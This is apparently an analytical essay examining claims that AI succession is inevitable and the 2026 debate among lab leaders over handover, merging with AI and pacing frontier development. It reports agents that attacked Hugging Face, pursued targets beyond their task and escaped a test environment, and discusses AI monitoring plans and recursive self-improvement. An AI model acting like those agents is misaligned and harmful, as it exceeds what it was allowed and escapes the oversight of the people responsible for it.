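In "The Merge", a December 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the process had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He wrote that it "probably cannot be stopped", arguing that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. That argument doesn't establish when an advance will happen. Physics also allows a permanent base on the Moon, but nobody has built one in the more than 50 years since the first landing.

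Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise, he said, humans might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk had used the image on Twitter in August 2014, when he said he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence but thought this was "increasingly probable".

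Musk has presented merging with AI as an engineering problem. He helped found Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. In Dubai in February 2017, he said that what mattered most was bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between a brain and a computer. People take in a great deal through their eyes but can send out only what they say or type. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast enough link they could "go along for the ride".

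The argument has four steps.

1. AI will become far more capable than any unaided person.
2. People who are far less capable than AI will lose their influence over events.
3. A person with a fast link to an AI shares its capability.
4. People who want to keep their influence therefore need a fast link.

Step 3 is the weakest, because a faster link speeds up communication but not thought. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each decision that an AI refers to her, one minute reading and replying and four minutes thinking. She gets through 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. An implant that made the reading and replying instant would raise that to 120. If the AI is making 10,000 decisions a day, she still has to approve nearly all of them without considering them.

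In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing video games. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate. The estimate depends on what counts as a bit of thought, so it may be too low, but Musk would need it to be too low by a very large factor.

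A link between a brain and an AI would also let each influence the other. As evidence that the merge had begun, Altman said that algorithms were steering people, and he admitted that he had found it hard to resist them. If a phone can do that, a more capable system connected directly to the brain could presumably influence people much more. The phrase "go along for the ride" also suggests that humans would be passengers, without control over where they were going.

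Chess players have already tried a mild form of merging. In the late 1990s and 2000s, a strong player working with a computer could beat either a human or a computer alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. The partnership helped while each side could do something the other couldn't, and faster communication between player and computer would not have kept it useful.

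Ray Kurzweil expects later implants to add thinking capacity instead of merely connecting people to a machine that thinks. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted human-level AI by 2029, tiny robots that connect the brain's outer layers to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and a millionfold expansion of human intelligence by 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argued that such machines are an extension of humanity because humans made them. "It did not come from Mars," he said. But the machines' human origin doesn't establish that people would be directing their own thinking if machines did almost all of it.

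The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune discusses alongside Kurzweil, goes further, warning that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, a thorough enough merger would be a form of succession, because it would replace each person who merged. A modest merger would avoid this problem but leave people far less capable than the AI.

#### Neuralink and Merge Labs

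Neuralink's implants do something much more modest than merge people with AI. They read signals from the part of the brain that plans movement, through 1,024 electrodes on thin threads, and let people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about moving. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second at moving a cursor in 2024, according to Neuralink, compared with about 10 for the company's own engineers using a mouse. That is remarkable for someone who can't move his hands, but it wouldn't help an able-bodied user keep pace with a superintelligence.

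Musk owns a large part of Neuralink, which raised $650 million in 2025. The medical market alone could support a good business, but the claim that everyone will need an implant implies a far larger one. Altman has a similar interest. He co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI, and which hopes to reach the brain with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. He also helps run OpenAI, whose products might make merging with AI seem necessary, and Merge Labs would sell a way to do it. Kurzweil advises Subsense, a third brain-interface company.

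These interests are a reason to examine step 1 as well as step 3. Merging is necessary only if AI will outgrow people regardless. Altman's November 2026 proposal that labs limit how far AI may exceed people would weaken the case for merging. His 2017 post had already ended by asking for worldwide coordination, which is an odd request about something that can't be stopped, though coordination might still have affected how it went.

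### Should humans welcome their successors?

The best-known story about succession is second-hand. Musk has often said that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. Page does not appear to have given his own version in public. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was at the party where the two men argued, gives a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his telling, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, since he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which Musk has funded. Later accounts disagree about the year of the argument, which is 2013 in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk and 2015 in the New York Times.

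The charge of speciesism supports less than Page reportedly wanted it to. Philosophers use the word for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Someone who thinks this is wrong might conclude that people must not mistreat a digital mind that can suffer, but it doesn't follow that such a mind should inherit the planet from humans, even if it is more intelligent.

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a talk recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai that people should prepare for "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI" and not fear it. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He set out the premises of his argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025.

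1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. His conclusion covers more than succession, because augmented humans who stayed in control would have merged with AI successfully. It therefore includes both the outcome Musk fears and the one he hopes for.

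Even if each premise is plausible, the conclusion may not be inevitable. If each of the four is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 66%. For that chance to reach 99%, each premise would need to be about 99.75% likely.

The first premise is true, but countries can restrain a technology without a world government. Starting in 1987, during the Cold War, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since the 1990s, yet nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby. Sutton could reply that superintelligence would be far more profitable than cloning and harder to replace than the chemicals. This is a good reply, but it makes his third premise a forecast about incentives and policy, which people can change.

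Sutton's second premise has no date, and he regards large language models, today's dominant approach, as a dead end because they learn to imitate text and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. An executive who cites Sutton's confidence to support a prediction of superintelligence by 2028 therefore leaves out his reasoning.

What humans have done to other animals is one very good example in favour of the fourth premise. The pattern is much weaker among humans. Politicians could not have designed the hydrogen bomb, but the physicists who did worked for them because the politicians controlled the money, the law and the army. Whether superintelligence would be more like those physicists or more like humans among chimpanzees depends on how wide the gap in intelligence is, whether the AI wants power, and how much power people give it.

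#### From "will" to "should"

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome the result. Everyone alive will die, which is a reason to make a will but not to be glad or to close the hospitals. Sutton also needs a premise about value, because what is the case doesn't by itself establish what ought to be, as David Hume pointed out in 1740.

He said on the podcast that people can choose to see AI as their offspring and take pride in its achievements, or see it as alien and be horrified. Parents do take pride in children who surpass them, but they also usually expect their children to share some of their values and look after them in old age, and neither is guaranteed with AI. AI could also displace people in the middle of their lives, whereas children take over as their parents age. The comparison works well if the successors turn out to be kind, and most of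 the argument is about whether they will.

Sutton also places AI in a cosmic history that runs from dust to stars, to life that copies itself, and then to beings that life has designed. He thinks people should be proud to start the last stage. But a stage is not better just because it comes later, and a designed being could be much less worth having than a person. If it had no experiences, it could not appreciate anything it achieved. Experts disagree about whether AI could have experiences. Fortune quotes Mustafa Suleyman saying that "AIs are not conscious" and reports that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers will soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness.

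The most defensible version of Sutton's view is the practical claim that if people can't prevent succession, it might go better if they cooperate with the new minds than if they treat them as enemies. That would justify preparing, and perhaps some courtesy. But the argument depends entirely on the premise that nobody can prevent succession, and it would be a bad reason to stop trying to prevent it if the chance of success were even 10%.

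Verdon is blunter than Sutton, who asks how people should feel about their successors. In his notes on effective accelerationism, Verdon professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

### The "silent consensus"

Few people who run AI companies now defend succession in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect it anyway. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he called this the "silent consensus" and said it existed because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

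Some anecdotal evidence supports him. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation between the writer Ruxandra Teslo and an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". This is one anonymous remark. Teslo says such thinking is not unusual in San Francisco, though she had been there for only three weeks.

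OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, explains how the outcome could come about without anyone choosing it. The essay gives Ball's own views, not the company's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can, even people using AI. Human managers would then only slow the firm down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. If this happened throughout the economy, the market might come to serve the demands of machines more than those of people.

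How quickly fully automated firms would take business from human-run firms depends on how much human involvement slows growth. If automated firms grew by 20% a year and human-run firms by 15%, and the two groups started equal, the automated firms would have about 70% of the combined business after 20 years. That would give governments time to react, but they would have much less time if human involvement cut a firm's growth by half or more.

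Ball's mechanism explains why one firm can't hold out better than it explains why a country can't, because a law requiring human approval for certain decisions would slow every domestic firm equally. Foreign competitors would remain a problem, as they do in the race argument. Owners who stop managing a firm also keep the right to intervene, though that right is of little use if nobody understands what the firm is doing.

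Ball wants humans to stay in charge because they built society and its history, a position he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* questions whether this reason is good enough, and objects that his remedies could restrict knowledge of AI to a few trusted companies, presumably including his employer. The student journal's account of his lecture is hostile, but any assessment of a plan to limit AI should consider who would still control the technology.

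### The handover dispute of November 2026

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that companies had to guard against accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). He also said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, the day before the company was due to list its shares (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

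Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, responded to the Anthropic researcher's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a post on X that began, "Superintelligence is arriving." According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang thought that AI was already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He also thought AI could soon automate AI research, which he judged much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. But experimentation may be a larger obstacle than his list suggests, because AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive chips, while a mathematician can check a proof on paper.

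Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unlimited recursive self-improvement, or of a system 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces.

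Wang is therefore very confident that superintelligence will arrive but denies that its form is settled. The two views are compatible. However, if nobody can control a system 1,000 times more capable than people, keeping control means not building one, and he did not say whether Meta would build one.

Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, made this objection within a day or so. Common Dreams quotes him as agreeing with the thrust of the essay but noting that it doesn't say Meta will slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. He wanted labs to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

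Wang partly answered this in a follow-up. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the White House accord on safety, and that Zuckerberg had asked all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. This would be a real change, but it is a weak limit because the amount left for research would still grow with the total. If a lab gave customers 80% of its computing power and doubled its total every year, the remaining 20% would equal its entire current total in a little over two years. The rule would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve and is trying to catch up with its rivals.

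EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Musk endorsed Wang's warning. Four months earlier, he had said he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to. He has also recently repeated that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

#### Amodei's reply

Amodei joined the argument on 25 November in response to a news report, not to Wang. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If AI can be shown to prevent deaths better than people can, insisting on human control leads to more deaths.

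Mills also cited on-the-record remarks by Amodei. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". In November 2024 he said AI systems would one day lead research projects and order humans around. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. These remarks are about particular kinds of work, and none amounts to a wish for AI to govern.

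Amodei called the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by saying it decides faster and better than democracy, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination. He applied the same argument "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks will often be worth automating. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer thezvi found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

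This directly answers Sutton's fourth premise by denying that greater ability gives anyone a right to rule. It is hard to apply, because governing consists largely of tasks. An AI that decides one disability claim is performing a task. If it decides all of them, drafts the rules and advises the minister on whether they work, the minister still has the final say, but she may have no independent way of knowing when to overrule the AI. Amodei acknowledges that there are countless hard cases and no easy answers.

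He wants limits specifically on AI building new AI systems. Anthropic said earlier in the month that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. But Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). How much this matters depends on how well people review that code.

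Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. The complaint is fair to the extent that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei had commercial reasons of his own for a firm denial, since his company had been public for less than a week and its shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

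thezvi doubts that any of the labs has an alternative to a handover. He argues that every plan he knows of for staying in charge of superintelligent AI is either worse or unstable, and that the only real alternative is not to build it. He considers a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use trusted AI systems to monitor others and keep the untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. The plan works only if AI does not improve too fast, and thezvi points out that Barak has no good method for enforcing a speed limit. That no one has found a stable plan yet is weak evidence that none exists, but it is a strong reason not to build the system first and look for the plan afterwards.

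The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that Amodei's democratic principles don't fit what his company does. He wrote in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that no one had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, "nor would they if given the chance". Lovely can't be sure how such a vote would go. But if legitimacy matters more than efficiency in deciding whether AI should govern, it is hard to see why it should matter less in deciding whether anyone may build an AI capable of governing.

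## How do calls to slow AI fit with claims that it cannot be stopped?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that people could steer AI progress but couldn't stop it. He called any substantial slowdown untenable in the first of his three 2026 essays on AI's dangers, but demanded one in the second, eight months later. He still says that nobody can stop AI altogether.

### What Amodei said in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in which it would gain almost unimaginable power. He then cautioned that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined, that some or all of the dangers might never appear, and that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" about them. These doubts concern the speed and the dangers, so they are compatible with his claim that the passage itself is inevitable.

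He made his claim about stopping AI near the end, in three steps.

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, mostly data and raw computation, that its creation was "probably inevitable" once people had invented the transistor.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

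The first step implies very little about timing. The transistor dates from 1947, so the claim is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2027 or in 2227. The claim also fits poorly with Amodei's policy of denying advanced chips to China. If governments can hold China back by withholding chips, they could hold anybody back the same way, at least for the few years he thinks it would work.

The second step concerns a single company, so only the third is an argument against a law. That argument depends entirely on what authoritarian governments, in practice China, would do.

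Even in January, Amodei thought some slowing was possible, which he called a "slight moderation". As in 2025, he wanted chip controls to give the democracies a few years for more careful work, and he thought a common legal framework could restrain the race between their companies.

In the same essay he criticised people who believe that AI doom is inevitable, calling the belief "false and self-fulfilling". He didn't consider whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might be self-fulfilling too.

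### Two reasons and three steps

In July Amodei signed an open letter from frontier lab employees asking for the ability to slow AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, several other Anthropic founders also signed, and the company endorsed the letter, citing the need for "tools to deliberately pace the frontier". Asking for such tools makes sense only if someone could build them.

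In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", going after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

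Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but neither makes one easier to arrange. The first arguably makes a slowdown harder to arrange, because a company gains more by breaking an agreement when AI is improving faster. In January, Amodei's main objection was that nobody could enforce a slowdown, and his three steps partly address this.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
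- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

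The evaluators deal with part of the enforcement problem, but only in countries that let them in. Amodei had no comparable mechanism for China, so the third step in his January argument still applied.

He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not scheme or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a decent argument about alignment research, but it works less well for the other uses he now has for extra time, such as public deliberation. Governments could have used 2023 to work out how to inspect data centres and who should employ the evaluators, and neither task required a model capable of deception.

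### Speed limits in law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing requirement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) explains that the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

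Amodei most wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one, and compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

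The length of the wait matters. If every model needed its immediate predecessor's help, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. Older models can also keep working during the wait. So the rule prevents runaway progress within days and gives people time to examine each model, but it doesn't limit how much better each generation can be than the last.

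Amodei's position over the year changed on slowing AI and hardly at all on stopping it.

| Question | January | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can or should anyone stop AI? | No, the idea is untenable | Pacing does not mean halting | No, it is "both infeasible and undesirable" |
| Can or should anyone slow it? | Slightly, but not substantially | Yes, companies must | Yes, and the law should require it |
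| What about China? | It would keep going, so deny it chips | Seek coordination, if possible | Seek coordination and keep the chip controls |
| Who acts first? | Democratic governments, through chip controls and regulation | Anthropic, with embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with delays and a waiting period |

His position changed less than the words "untenable" and "must" suggest. In January he already hoped for a buffer of a few years, gained by holding China back. In September he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but by then he wanted American companies to slow down too.

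#### Infeasible or undesirable?

Amodei calls stopping AI both infeasible and undesirable, and he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, it will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns feasibility, and it applies only to a pause that authoritarian states don't join. The other two would be reasons to continue even if every government were ready to stop, so his argument that AI cannot be stopped is partly an argument that it should not be.

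thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to settle the matter by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. If he would, then everything turns on diplomacy and inspection. If he wouldn't, those problems are beside the point, and he should rest his case on the benefits and on his belief that AI can be made safe. thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes that. Amodei does add that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind, which is a claim about one company and doesn't conflict with his view that the industry as a whole cannot.

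The Anthropic CEO's treatment of China also makes a joint slowdown less likely. Falcucci points out in a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that the CEO's September essay invited China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The law scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

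If China refuses such terms, Amodei can cite the refusal as proof that authoritarian states won't slow down. Bauschard adds that Amodei's fear of Chinese domination is hard to reconcile with his fear of AI escaping human control, since the United States might not control its own AI either.

### How other leaders responded

Slowing down was already a respectable idea inside the labs. Days before Amodei's September essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards.

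Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they had built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His doubt that research would slow fits his remark in July that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to.

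Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) makes a fuller case for slowing releases but not research. It compares AI labs with drug companies, which may develop dangerous compounds if they test them before selling them. The comparison fails at the point that worried Amodei most. A drug doesn't leave the laboratory by itself, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside the company, before customers see the new model. Controls on release wouldn't have prevented the escape and wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement.

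Zuckerberg has favoured a different restraint, in which labs devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement. Trump refused to slow down because he expects the winner of the AI race to win everything, and China also objected.

Huang was the bluntest opponent of a slowdown among the executives. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to proceed "as fast as we can". Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed was no excuse for releasing unsafe products. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that only weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

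Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, so a slowdown in training would probably reduce its sales. But neither of his remarks is an inevitability claim, since in both he assumes that companies can choose their speed.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI resumed training GPT-6 Astra after just over two weeks, and in September it paused work on its most capable models. Most of Anthropic's measures are newer. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. The company also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself,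 CEO says*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. The delay had freed staff to work on security, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

These pauses show that a leading lab can interrupt its most important work under heavy commercial pressure and stay in business. That counts against the view that companies are driven by forces they cannot resist. Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's first pause, because OpenAI had little choice but to investigate agents that had misbehaved.

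The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether the whole industry could stop. Each company set its own terms, could resume when it liked, and held back for weeks rather than years. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's January argument predicts a rival's refusal to wait, but anyone would also expect it without a rule that binds Google.

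Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The competitor most likely to catch up during such a delay is another American lab, which is subject to the same laws. An American law could remove most of that risk without any agreement from Beijing.

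### "Someone else will build it"

The argument that restraint is futile because someone else will build the technology has a sound core. Suppose that ten firms could each build a dangerous system, that each has a 90% chance of abstaining, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten abstain is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so there is a 65% chance that at least one builds it, even though every firm is very likely to hold back. To get that chance down to about 10%, each firm would have to be 99% likely to abstain. With only two firms capable of building the system, it would be 19%.

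A shared binding rule replaces the ten firms' separate decisions with one. If the rule has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that anyone builds falls from 65% to 10%, even though no firm has become more responsible.

But the rule has to cover the firms most likely to build the system. If it binds eight firms and leaves out two foreign firms that are each 90% likely to abstain, the chance that somebody builds is 27%. If the two outsiders are each only 50% likely to abstain, the chance rises to about 78%. If one of them is certain to build, the rule can only affect when the system arrives and who builds it first. In January, Amodei assumed that an outsider was certain to build. The September call for global coordination makes sense only if he no longer thinks so.

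One firm's choice can also make a difference even if "someone else will probably build it." In the first example, a firm that builds makes the outcome certain. If it abstains, the chance that at least one of the other nine builds is 61%, so abstaining reduces the risk by 39 percentage points. If the other nine were each only 50% likely to abstain, its abstaining would reduce the risk by about 0.2 points, and the excuse that its choice makes no difference would be nearly true. A firm that uses this excuse should therefore estimate what the others would do, allowing for how they might respond to its own choice. Altman matched Amodei's commitment on evaluators almost immediately, which suggests that these decisions aren't independent.

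Anthropic was founded on a version of the argument. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company describes its work as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the field to others. The bet succeeds only if powerful AI would arrive at about the same speed without Anthropic, Anthropic builds it more safely than whoever would have taken its place, and its presence does not speed up the others much.

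Amodei concedes part of the last condition, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's example more than makes up for this, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. thezvi likes the method but thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He argues that even the best safety practices in the industry are still woefully inadequate.

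### Who should do the pacing?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He does not oppose slowing down, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to Amodei designing the slowdown.

Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also argued that if the labs pay evaluators as much as their own staff, the evaluators will depend on the companies they check. If somebody else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

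Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. In November he went further, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He also wanted states to be able to pass stronger rules in most areas. These positions largely answer the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself. The question of who pays the evaluators remains, though Congress could charge the labs a fee and have a public agency employ the evaluators.

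The record of outside evaluation is mixed so far. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began assessing Anthropic in October and soon published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News. The finding is alarming, but it might also please investors. thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

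Karpf's other main objection is financial. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that Anthropic had been telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share.

A long pause is harder for a company with public shareholders, because they can sell when revenue slips. Amodei could reply that Anthropic can only lead a race to the top if it stays at the frontier, which takes a lot of money. That is reasonable, but it would excuse almost any commercial decision, so it needs a limit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This allows them to pause but doesn't specify when they should.

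Anthropic announced its delays eleven days after the listing, and its shares were trading up about 10% that day, at $101.10. One day's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish short delays. They may even see a model too powerful to release as good news about the company. A pause long enough for Anthropic to lose its lead would be a much better test of the conflict Karpf describes.

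Other critics, like Andreessen and Burry, suspect that the rules would protect the leaders from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that only large labs could afford the lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes a similar complaint about compliance costs. One reply is to exempt smaller companies, and Amodei noted in January that safety laws in California and New York already exempt those with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include most start-ups. Le Pogam also argued that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch. That worry is harder to dismiss, because a body that can block a model can also be captured or make mistakes, and a company would need some way to appeal.

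Other critics say the November plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody knows how to predict a model's dangers reliably, so reviewing models case by case could give companies a stamp of approval for carrying on. The best defence of Amodei's plan is that waiting periods and inspections would give scientists more time to learn how to make such predictions. But if they hadn't learned by the time a dangerous model was ready, it would pass the tests anyway.

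Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Whether or not it passes, the bill is a concrete proposal against which to test Amodei's judgment of "infeasible."

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agreed with much of the essay but distrusted Anthropic. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes to see whether Anthropic supports it.

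## How accurate have these leaders' earlier predictions been?

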